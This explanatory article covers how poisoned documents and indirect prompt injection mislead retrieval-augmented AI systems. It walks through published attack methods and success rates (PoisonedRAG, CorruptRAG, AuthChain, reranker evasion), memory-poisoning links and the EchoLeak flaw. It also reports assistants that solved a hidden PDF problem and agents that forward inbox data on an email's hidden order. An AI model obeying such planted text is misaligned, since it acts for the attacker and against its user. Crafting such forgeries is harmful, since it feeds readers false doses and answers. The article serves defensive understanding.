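# How Manipulated Sources Can Mislead AI Systems, and When That Threatens Critical Infrastructure

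## How do AI systems retrieve information, and what does integrity mean for them?

A large language model is a program that produces text after learning from a very large body of it. By itself, it can draw only on its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and these stop changing when training ends. Many AI systems therefore search before they answer. Software fetches documents that look relevant and passes them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The collection a system can retrieve from, whether a private archive or the open web, is its corpus. Search engines use RAG to produce AI summaries, the AI-written answers above their lists of links, and many workplace assistants use it to answer questions from manuals and policies.

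Searching before answering keeps an AI system's answers current and lets readers check them against a source. It also lets whoever writes the documents influence the answers. That influence matters more in critical infrastructure than it may for a restaurant tip. Critical infrastructure is the systems and services whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety. Much of it depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes and equipment, such as pumps, turbines and signals.

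### From question to answer

Take a clinic whose assistant answers staff questions from the clinic's own files. A nurse asks it for the daily dose of a drug.

Before the nurse types anything, software has cut the clinic's guidelines and leaflets into chunks of a paragraph or two and used a trained model to turn each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The model gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. When the nurse asks a question, the system turns it into a vector in the same way and picks the k chunks whose vectors are closest to it, where k is a number set by the builder.

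Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the design its name and a precise form. Their system weighted a passage z for a question x like this:

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

Here d(z) and q(x) are the vectors of the passage and the question, and the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A passage whose sum comes out two points higher than another's gets about seven times its weight. In one version, the system kept the top k passages, estimated how likely each possible answer y was given each passage, and added up those estimates in proportion to the weights:

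p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages

Neither line accounts for who wrote a passage, when it was written or whether it is true. The system retrieves a passage because it resembles the question. It uses other signals, such as filters or a ranking by quality, only if its builders add them.

The corpus in those experiments was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words, and the system retrieved 5 or 10 passages for each input during training. On a standard set of factual questions, the best version gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for a much larger model that answered from its parameters alone. When none of the retrieved passages held the correct answer, the system still got 11.8% of those questions right, so the model was combining what it retrieved with what it had learned in training. Lewis and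 colleagues could also update the system's knowledge by swapping the document collection, with no retraining. They presented this as an advantage, but it also means that anyone else who can change the documents can change the answers just as easily.

Current products build on this basic design. In the simple version that Microsoft describes for its Azure AI Search service, the application sends one query and puts the top-ranked results into the model's input next to the question. The search can match keywords as well as vectors, and a second program, called a reranker, may reorder the results to better fit the question. For harder questions, Microsoft offers "agentic retrieval", in which a language model first splits the question into smaller ones and the searches then run in parallel. For the nurse, these might cover the standard dose, the adjustment for weak kidneys and the interactions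 with the patient's other drugs. Microsoft's cost example assumes three such subqueries with up to 50 chunks reranked for each, so answering one question may involve reranking up to 150 chunks.

### Three places to look, and who can write there

Anyone can publish a page on the open web, and on many sites anyone can add to other people's pages. Google says its AI summaries use the ordinary Search index and ranking, and that the model runs related queries alongside the user's. It also says that its quality ranking and spam filters protect the AI features, and that planting inauthentic mentions around the web helps less than people think.

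An AI system that runs many searches may still draw on few independent sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied deep-research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source systems. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved were from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users supply the content. The same few pages also kept recurring. One system fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. The researchers chose topics where community advice is popular and manipulation is profitable, so these shares do not apply to web questions in general. Reliance on user-supplied content also depends on a system's design. Such sites supplied 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini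 Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent.

A data void is a subject on which little reliable information exists online, so poor sources dominate the results. A retriever that returns the k passages closest to a query will still return k passages on such a subject, however bad they are. A developer can set a minimum score, but if the score measures similarity to the query, a poor source on the right subject still passes.

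The risk of poisoning in a private corpus depends on who can add documents to it. Zhang and colleagues point out that poisoning experiments often assume write access to the corpus, which is often unrealistic for a proprietary or curated store. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, instead assumes an archive that takes in a company wiki, pages copied from the web or documents that users upload. Anyone who can edit the wiki is then a possible attacker, even without insider access. A search library like FAISS, which finds the nearest vectors, does not track who owns a document or control who may add one, and leaves that to the surrounding system. Each assumption about access holds for some archives. A clinic's archive is hard to poison if a pharmacist approves every file, but if its assistant also indexes leaflets downloaded from suppliers' websites, it is about as safe as those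 websites. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, describes a realistic outsider in such cases as able to insert documents but not to read or delete existing ones.

Stored memory is the least familiar of these places. Some assistants keep notes between sessions and search them later as they would any other corpus. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes how this works in one type of agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks in steps. If the agent judges a task successful, it saves the request with a record of its own reasoning. When a similar request arrives, it retrieves that record, treats it as trustworthy and imitates the procedure. Because the assistant writes these notes itself, outsiders have to get it to store what they want, and some already try. Early in 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages.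 Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request that includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. These were attempts at advertising and required no break-in. In June, Microsoft (2026) added that a corrupted memory takes effect later and outside its original context, where defences are often weaker and investigation is harder.

### Integrity without a break-in

Computer security groups its aims into a triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines all three in its glossary entry for *information security*. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information, and it fails if the clinic's patient records leak. Availability means timely and reliable access to information, and it fails if the assistant is down during a night shift. Integrity means guarding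 against improper modification or destruction, and includes authenticity. If someone changes a dose in the guideline, the guideline has lost its integrity, and the clinic may not notice because the assistant still answers as promptly as before.

For systems that search before they answer, the useful term is retrieval integrity, which means that what a system retrieves is authentic, unaltered and not planted to mislead it. Checking only that a file hasn't changed since it was stored is not enough, because a leaflet that was false when someone uploaded it would pass. In Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer argue for a broader notion of integrity, in which data should also be accurate when collected, complete, and from a trustworthy source. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) observes that the correctness of a RAG system depends on its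 corpus and on the process that selects from it, whereas for a model on its own the main concerns are the parameters and the prompt.

Retrieval integrity can fail while every component works as its builders intended. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a made-up restaurant. To avoid altering the live web, they intercepted an agent's search results and added one sentence praising the restaurant to the snippet from a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The agent's report then recommended the restaurant and cited the thread. The search engine had returned a relevant page, the retriever had passed on the text, and the model had summarised it. A real attacker would have needed only to post a comment, without stealing a password or altering software, so a security team looking for an intrusion would have found none. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues,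 2026) treats as central to the field that an attacker need not touch the model or the prompt that the user sees.

Retrieved information can be false even when retrieval integrity holds. Google's AI summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after the system surfaced an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Nobody had altered the joke or planted it to mislead a machine.

### Five ways to get a dose wrong

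If the correct dose of the nurse's drug is 10 milligrams a day and the assistant answers 20, the error could have arisen in any of at least five ways.

The model may have made the number up. This is called hallucination, a fluent, plausible statement with no basis. Retrieval makes hallucination rarer but does not eliminate it, as the digital rights group Access Now stresses in *Artificial Insecurity* (2026). The model can have the correct leaflet in its input and still write 20. Access Now counts such errors as integrity failures in their own right, even though no adversary is involved. This is fair if integrity means that users can rely on what they are told.

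Or the assistant may have retrieved the clinic's own old guideline, from when the recommended dose was 20. The document is genuine, but somebody forgot to withdraw it.

A third possibility is training-data poisoning, which means placing false material where it will be used to train a model, so that the model learns the falsehood. NIST (2025) describes one way this can happen. Publishers of training sets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the texts, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. If a model learns the wrong dose this way, the error is present in every clinic that uses the model.

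In retrieval poisoning, the model itself is sound, but someone has planted or altered a document so that the system retrieves it and gives a false answer. Here it might be a forged leaflet that states 20 milligrams as fact and is worded to resemble the questions nurses ask. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 deal mainly with malicious material that enters the corpus before retrieval. Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Propagandists can target both training and retrieval through LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with false claims so that language models learn or retrieve them.

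The last case, indirect prompt injection, also starts with a planted document, but this one contains instructions for the model. For example, a leaflet's visible text gives the correct dose, while a hidden line instructs any assistant that processes it to double the figure. The model follows that instruction as if the nurse had typed it. This can happen because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

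NIST's taxonomy classifies knowledge base poisoning as indirect prompt injection, since both depend on control over what the model will read. The distinction still matters in practice because a filter that looks for commands may catch a hidden instruction, but it cannot detect a forged leaflet that contains only a wrong number.

All five look the same to the nurse. Someone investigating afterwards needs a record of which passages the model received. Some systems, including Microsoft's agentic retrieval, can return their sources and a log of their searches.

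| Cause | What the retrieved passages show | What mends it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The right dose, or no dose | Checking answers against the passages |
| Outdated document | A genuine guideline with the old dose | Replacing the guideline |
| Training-data poisoning | The right dose, or no dose | Correcting or replacing the model |
| Retrieval poisoning | A false dose in a planted or altered document | Removing the document and closing the way in |
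| Indirect prompt injection | Text that gives the assistant orders | The same, plus limits on what retrieved text can set off |

Two pairs of causes are hard to tell apart from the record. Hallucination and training-data poisoning can leave identical traces, and searching the training data is unlikely to help because, according to NIST, detecting poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult. An outdated guideline and a forged one may also look alike. To distinguish them, the clinic needs provenance, a checkable record of where a document came from and who has changed it.

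## How can a planted document change an AI system's answer?

A forged leaflet in a clinic's files can change an AI system's answer only if a search retrieves it and the model copies its number into the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), first posted in February 2024, states these as two conditions that a planted text must meet. Researchers have built later attacks on this work or compared them with it.

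### Two conditions

The retrieval condition is that the planted text must resemble the question closely enough to enter the top k. With p for the planted passage, x for the question and the same vectors as before:

d(p) · q(x) > s_k(x)

Here s_k(x) is the score of the k-th best genuine passage. If the system passes five passages to the model, the planted one only has to score higher than the fifth-best genuine one.

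The generation condition is that the model must give the attacker's chosen answer, y*, when it has only the planted text to read:

LLM(x, {p}) = y*

In practice the model usually reads p next to several other passages, so a text can meet this condition and still fail. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text which produces the answer on its own will also produce it more often in company. The attack success rate for a single planted text is then roughly a product:

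success rate ≈ Pr(p enters the top k) × Pr(the model answers y*, given that p is in the top k)

The first factor depends on the retriever and on how many good, genuine passages the corpus contains. The second depends on the model and on the other text it is given. A system can be strong on one and weak on the other, but a published success rate combines the two.

### The same forgery on two subjects

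Suppose the clinic's system uses k = 5, and an attacker has planted one leaflet that gives a dose of 20 milligrams where 10 is correct. The leaflet scores 0.84 against the nurse's question. The table compares the results for a common drug, which has many leaflets and guidelines, with those for a rare one. All the scores are invented.

| Place | Common drug | Rare drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genuine, 10 mg (0.91) | Planted, 20 mg (0.84) |
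| 2 | Genuine, 10 mg (0.90) | Genuine, 10 mg (0.79) |
| 3 | Genuine, 10 mg (0.88) | Genuine, about another drug (0.61) |
| 4 | Genuine, 10 mg (0.87) | Genuine, about another drug (0.58) |
| 5 | Genuine, 10 mg (0.86) | Genuine, gives no dose (0.55) |
| 6 (not passed on) | Planted, 20 mg (0.84) | Genuine, gives no dose (0.52) |

For the common drug, the fifth-best genuine passage scores 0.86. The planted leaflet scores lower, so the model never receives it and the attack fails. The attacker could then reword the leaflet to match the question more closely. If it scored 0.89, it would rank third and push out the weakest genuine passage, but the model would still receive four passages that give 10 and one that gives 20. Or the attacker could plant five leaflets that each score 0.92. They would take all five places, and the model would receive no genuine passages, even though every correct passage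 was still in the corpus.

For the rare drug, the threshold is 0.52, and the forged leaflet scores well above it. Only one of the other four passages gives the right dose, so the model has one source for the correct dose and one for the false dose. Without that correct passage, the subject would be a data void and the forgery would be the only source. The attacker did the same work in both cases, but the amount of genuine material differed.

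### Five planted texts per question

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three standard question sets, which the later papers also use. Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) and HotpotQA (5.2 million) draw on Wikipedia, and HotpotQA's questions require the system to combine several facts. MS MARCO (8.8 million) draws on web documents collected through Microsoft's Bing. From each set, the researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five short texts supporting each wrong answer. In the stricter version of the test, the attacker could not see the corpus or query the retriever or the model.

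The systems gave the attacker's answer to between 88% and 99% of the questions, and the rate was above 90% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. The models, which included GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, are long out of date, so these rates describe only past systems. The results were still surprising because the default system, built on PaLM 2, gave the attacker's wrong answer 91% to 99% of the time with the planted texts, but answered only 70% to 83% of the questions correctly without them.

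A larger corpus did not prevent the attack. When the researchers planted their texts among 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, as one would expect if only the top few search results affect the answer. It succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time, against an agent that searched in several steps.

They also tested the two conditions separately. Texts that only matched the question reached the top five almost every time but produced the attacker's chosen answer in only 2% to 6% of cases. Texts that argued for the falsehood without trying to match the question's wording succeeded in 57% of cases on MS MARCO, 69% on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA. So ordinary disinformation that nobody had tuned for a retriever worked more often than not, because a paragraph that argues for a false answer tends to resemble the question anyway.

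The damage was also narrow. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 unrelated questions. In the stricter setting, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checks a system with a sample of everyday questions would probably not notice the attack.

An appendix to the longer version, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), breaks down the results by how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with all five. One planted text probably succeeds so often against four genuine ones because many of the genuine ones don't support the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrieved five texts from a clean corpus for each of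 50 Natural Questions queries and had a model judge how many supported the correct answer. For most queries, fewer than three did. Much of what a retriever returns is on the subject but doesn't answer the question, so many questions about well-known facts are closer to the rare drug than to the common one.

### One text instead of five

Planting five texts for every question takes more work and is easier to notice than planting one, so later researchers planted only one. A single text could not crowd out the genuine passages, so they had to make the model base its answer on one false passage instead of several true ones.

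CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, plants a text that mentions the correct answer but presents it as out of date. In the stricter setting, it succeeded in 84% to 98% of cases, compared with 52% to 83% for PoisonedRAG restricted to one text. CorruptRAG did about as well when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of five, even though other passages far outnumbered the planted one.

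*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution to the planted document. The document also covers every element of the question, so that a model can find the whole answer in one place. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the claim into a short history in which invented events overturned the old answer and a series of authorities now agree on the new one.

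| Study | Planted texts per question | Models | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | Eight, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 88–97% | 93–99% | 89–96% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 1 | Four, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 85–97% | 84–98% | 85–96% |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | Four small Llama and Qwen models | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

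The rows can't be read as a ranking, because results for the same attack vary widely between studies. The simpler version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 89% to 97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset when its inventors tested it, but on 47% to 58% when tested by Lu and colleagues, who used other models, another retriever and a different way of judging success.

The ToxicRAG figures need particular care because Lu and colleagues did not search the full collections. For Natural Questions, they indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, one for each target question. Almost half the index was false, as was almost half of what the system retrieved on average, although many of those texts must have concerned other questions. This is weak evidence of whether a system would retrieve one planted document from among millions. The MS MARCO test is more informative because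 its index held 9,139 genuine passages. The system retrieved at least one planted text for 66% of the questions, and the models gave the false answer for 61% to 63%. If most of those texts were written for the question at hand, retrieval was the main obstacle, and the models usually gave the false answer once the text was retrieved. Lu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that each figure comes from a single run.

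### What a reranker changes

The basic systems in these tests passed the retriever's top results straight to the model. Many products put a reranker in between. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested its effect in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. Their retriever fetched 100 candidates, and their reranker picked the final five. They had tuned the reranker on ordinary questions and clean texts, with no examples of attacks. They also attached the question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the advantage planted texts gain by repeating the question.

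The reranker made the older attacks much less effective. On Natural Questions, with the small model Llama 3 8B and five planted texts per question, success rates fell from 72.6% to 34.8% for PoisonedRAG, from 85.8% to 3.0% for the simpler version of CorruptRAG, and from 85.0% to 27.2% for a more fluent version. According to Yang and colleagues, this is because a reranker processes the question and the passage together and can detect an incoherent passage, whereas a retriever compares vectors that it computed separately for each. The reranker also raised the share of correct answers when there was no attack, so a builder who adds one to improve quality also gets this protection.

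The researchers then designed a new attack to exploit the reranker. They had a model write texts in a style that rerankers score highly, then changed about 1% of the characters to raise the scores further. On Natural Questions, this succeeded in 72.2% of cases with five texts per question and 58.6% with one. On MS MARCO, one text succeeded in 31.6% of cases. Adjusting the characters requires a copy of the reranker, but many rerankers are public, and texts tuned on one also worked against another. Without the character changes, five texts succeeded in 63.0% of cases.

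So the early success rates overstate the danger to a system with a well-tuned reranker if the attacker uses the early methods. An attacker who prepares for the reranker can recover much of the lost success rate. It is less clear how far this applies to stronger systems. Without an attack, the system in this test answered only 33% to 41% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset correctly, with or without a reranker, so it had fewer right answers to lose than a good product would.

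### What the laboratory tests assume

All these experiments give the attacker three advantages that a real one may lack.

These attacks assume that the attacker knows the questions in advance. Each planted text targets one question, and CorruptRAG also requires the correct answer. Rewording the questions barely changed AuthChain's success rate in tests by Chang and colleagues, and it lowered PoisonedRAG's by 6 to 12 percentage points in tests by Zou and colleagues. The attacker therefore doesn't need to predict the exact wording, but still has to foresee the subject and roughly what someone will want to know about it. When Chang and colleagues put three rounds of related conversation before the question, AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. They suspect that the earlier conversation contained evidence for the right answer.

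The attacker can also write to the corpus. Lu and colleagues say their study does not cover whether a given system allows this. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Chang and colleagues say they did not test private archives with strict access controls.

Finally, the collection stays fixed during the experiment, and nobody reverts the planted edit, reports the page or publishes a correction. The basic systems rank by similarity alone, while a web search engine also uses signals about a site's quality. The questions each have one short answer, which makes success easy to count, and most test sets hold just 100 of them. A 90% success rate in such a test is the chance that a planted text works once the attacker has guessed the question, gained access to the collection and avoided every human check, not the chance of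 fooling a commercial chatbot.

### One invented page on the open web

*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a February 2026 article by BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain, describes a test that had only one of these advantages, a known question. Germain published a page on his own little-visited website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first, ahead of made-up reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked, though Anthropic's Claude did not present it as fact.

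Germain had no access to any corpus beyond his own website, and he didn't use a program to tune the text. He needed neither, because no other source competed with his page on the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on it. In the terms of the worked example, the bar for entering the top k was close to zero, and no other passage named a different winner. Nothing in the model's training contradicted the claim either, because the contest never took place.

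He repeated the trick with a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. During the interview published as Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host searched for the subject, and Google's AI summary listed two of the invented officers with their cities and specialities.

These demonstrations don't measure a success rate, but they show that one page by one person can be enough to change a real product's answer within a day if almost nobody else has written about the subject. They don't show how the same products would answer if a planted page contradicted a dozen good ones. Germain expects AI tools to be reliable on common knowledge such as Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree, and less reliable on product recommendations, local businesses and breaking news. A single test also can't show whether Claude resisted because it never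 retrieved the page (a failure of the retrieval condition) or because it retrieved the page and discounted it (a failure of the generation condition).

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to imitate Germain by publishing a rival page in which she claimed to have won a later contest in Paris. The AI she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was because his claim by then appeared on more pages than hers, namely his own, a few blog posts and the BBC article, which repeated the ranking in order to say that it was false. If he is right, the first false claim to fill a gap has an advantage over the next one, and debunking it can make an AI more likely to repeat it.

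The practice also affects answers on serious subjects. Germain says he found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study the product's maker had put online, and financial answers that drew on sponsored content. He also cites a study of requests for the best product of some kind, which found that in about 44% of cases ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. Often the seller has written most of the available material on such subjects, even though they are not obscure to the people who ask about them.

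### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Many planted claims contradict what a model learned in training, but rejecting all text that does so would defeat the purpose of retrieval. A clinic, for example, wants its assistant to adopt a new dose when the guideline changes. The model may be unable to distinguish a forged update from a real one, and both CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG exploit this by presenting the false answer as new information.

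The tests also make the models more likely to rely on the documents. Zou and colleagues told their models to answer from the supplied texts and, if the texts held no answer, to say that they didn't know. A product whose instructions invite the model to question the texts might do better.

Chang and colleagues examined the conflict using 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents, assuming that later GPT models would also know the answers. They created false documents by replacing the right answer in genuine ones with a wrong answer, then mixed these with correct documents in different proportions. In a second version, they added signs of authority to the false documents. The figures show how often each model gave the wrong answer.

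| Model | Plain false text, half the documents correct | Plain false text, three quarters correct | With signs of authority, half correct | With signs of authority, three quarters correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 7.6% | 71.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 55.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 46.1% |

Learned knowledge and correct documents together protected the models well against plain falsehoods. GPT-4o, the newest of the three, resisted best and almost never gave the wrong answer when three quarters of the documents were correct. But when the false documents carried signs of authority and half the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer as often as GPT-4. Even when three quarters were correct, it gave the false answer 46.1% of the time. The models could probably have answered these questions correctly without any documents.

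GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the figures may not hold for the models in today's products. The ToxicRAG tests include a somewhat newer model, Qwen3 4B, which gave the attacker's answer to 91% of the Natural Questions, the highest rate of the four models. But it was also the smallest, and Lu and colleagues did not check which answers the models already knew, so the result doesn't show whether newer models rely too much on what they retrieve. Repeating Chang and colleagues' experiment on current models would test this more directly.

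The same study suggests that genuine publishers can help AI systems answer correctly despite false documents. Chang and colleagues rewrote genuine documents that supported the correct answer so that each covered every element of the question, as AuthChain's forgeries do. When three quarters of the documents given to GPT-4o were false, it answered 79.7% of the questions correctly with the original documents and 88.2% with the rewritten ones.

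## What happens when retrieved text contains instructions?

A document can also change what an AI system does without stating anything false. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment in which two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, prepared answer sheets for a five-question algebra quiz. One version of the PDF also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. Their algebra was correct, but the document's author, rather than the user, had changed the assignment.

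This is a mild case of indirect prompt injection. The user supplied the document here, but documents retrieved by a search reach the model in much the same way.

### One stream of text

Before a model answers, an application gathers the builder's standing instructions, the user's request, and any documents or emails it has fetched. The model receives these as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of how to detect injections, explains that the same layers of the network process every token, whatever its source. Nothing in the architecture separates instructions from other text. Conventional software keeps commands and data apart, so a spreadsheet cell can contain the words "delete this file" without deleting anything. A language model has to infer from wording and context which sentences to act on, and its training has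 made it good at following instructions.

Suppose a retrieved passage consists of harmless text p₀ and an instruction i, and the user's question is x. In a successful injection, roughly:

LLM(x, {p₀ + i}) ≈ LLM(x + i, {p₀})

The model responds as though the user had made two requests, the original one (x) and the instruction in the retrieved text (i). A forged leaflet doesn't change x. The clinic's assistant still tries to answer the nurse's question, but it states the wrong dose because the leaflet contains false information.

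This difference affects which defences help. A false dose matters only when someone asks about that drug, whereas an instruction can concern anything the assistant can do. Genuine documents also offer less protection against instructions. If four leaflets give a dose of 10 milligrams, the assistant has reason to doubt a fifth that gives 20, but comparing leaflets won't help it reject an order to send a file to a stranger. Fact-checking doesn't help much either, because an order is neither true nor false.

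The attacker still needs the system to retrieve the text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises earlier tests for showing what happens after retrieval but not whether an ordinary question would retrieve the malicious text. Getting it retrieved from a large archive is difficult because an instruction to forward messages doesn't resemble a question about doses, so the attacker has to surround it with text that does. The attacker doesn't have this problem with an assistant that summarises an inbox if it reads every new message.

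Text can redirect a model even when nobody intended it to. According to *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), real failures often come from harmless material that happens to look like an instruction, such as to-do notes, formatting hints and system logs. If a draft guideline in the clinic's archive contains the note "replace this table", the assistant might start rewriting the table instead of reading it. The paper reports an inverse scaling law for this weakness, meaning that larger models are less robust.

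The presence of an injection doesn't prove that it worked. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats an injection's presence and its success as separate events, and warns that a detector may flag attack-like wording without showing whether the attack controlled the response.

### From a slanted answer to an unauthorised action

The possible harm depends on what the system around the model can do. If the clinic's assistant can only answer questions from files, an injected instruction can make it leave out a warning or favour one supplier's product. That can be serious, but it affects only answers for which the system retrieves the document.

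If the assistant also has a memory, it may save a note to favour the supplier and keep doing so after someone deletes the leaflet.

An assistant can leak private data when it has access to that data, is exposed to malicious text, and has a way to send information out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Each is an ordinary feature, and an assistant that handles email may need all three.

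An assistant with tools can act on instructions in the text it retrieves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

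*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) examines the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. The paper notes that injected instructions can change which tools an agent uses, and in what order, without violating surface-level access controls. Because the agent uses permissions it already has, a log may show only an authorised account taking permitted actions.

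Attackers are already planting instructions for AI systems in real web pages and emails. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Finding such text proves that someone attempted an attack, but an investigator would need a record of what the agent did next to prove that it succeeded.

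### Instructions written into memory

Memory poisoning means getting unauthorised instructions or invented facts into an assistant's stored memory, where the assistant treats them as the user's own preferences. According to Microsoft, an attacker can hide an instruction in a document, email or web page that the assistant processes, trick the user into pasting it, or put it in a link that opens the assistant with a request already filled in.

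Microsoft's February 2026 study of "Summarize with AI" buttons examined links of this last kind. Its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, designed to save instructions favouring those companies in assistants' memories. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts inserted whole passages of marketing copy. Several prompts promoted health or financial services, where biased advice could do more damage. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools, including ready-made code for adding such buttons to a website, which their makers marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

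The study counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft did demonstrate, with a fictional website, that a click could leave the site listed as a trusted source in at least one assistant's memory. It also wrote that the technique's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

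The figure of 50 also doesn't measure how common the practice is. The researchers looked at links in email, so they would have missed a button on a page that nobody had emailed, and they counted each prompt once no matter how many people received it. Microsoft's most striking example, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider on a manipulated assistant's advice, is hypothetical. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may come to trust the comments strangers post there, but this is hypothetical too.

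Unlike a hidden line in a leaflet, the instruction in these links arrives in the user's own message box, as if the user had typed it. A model that perfectly separated its user's requests from retrieved text could therefore still obey it. Letting people see what an assistant has saved helps more. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, has a settings page where users can review and delete stored memories. A product could also ask users before it saves anything that came from a link.

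### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that can draw on an organisation's emails, files and chats. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it that they named EchoLeak. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an attacker could have stolen sensitive data by sending an email, without the recipient having to do anything. Aim Security called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

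The flaw arose from the combination Willison describes. Copilot processed text from outsiders, had access to internal data, and could send that data out. The researchers called it an "LLM scope violation", in which a model leaks internal data that the attacker has no right to see. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the data an attacker could reach included chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system for organisations. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

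Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the researchers published their findings in June. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* lists EchoLeak among real-world incidents, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Willison wrote that similar data-stealing attacks had already turned up in a dozen other products, and he expected more wherever a system combines the same elements.

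### Keeping instructions apart from material

The simplest remedy is to mark retrieved text as untrusted. The application puts delimiters around each document or labels it as reference material only. This takes little effort and works with almost any model. But the model processes the markers as part of the same text, and *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that an attacker can write content that weakens or bypasses them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

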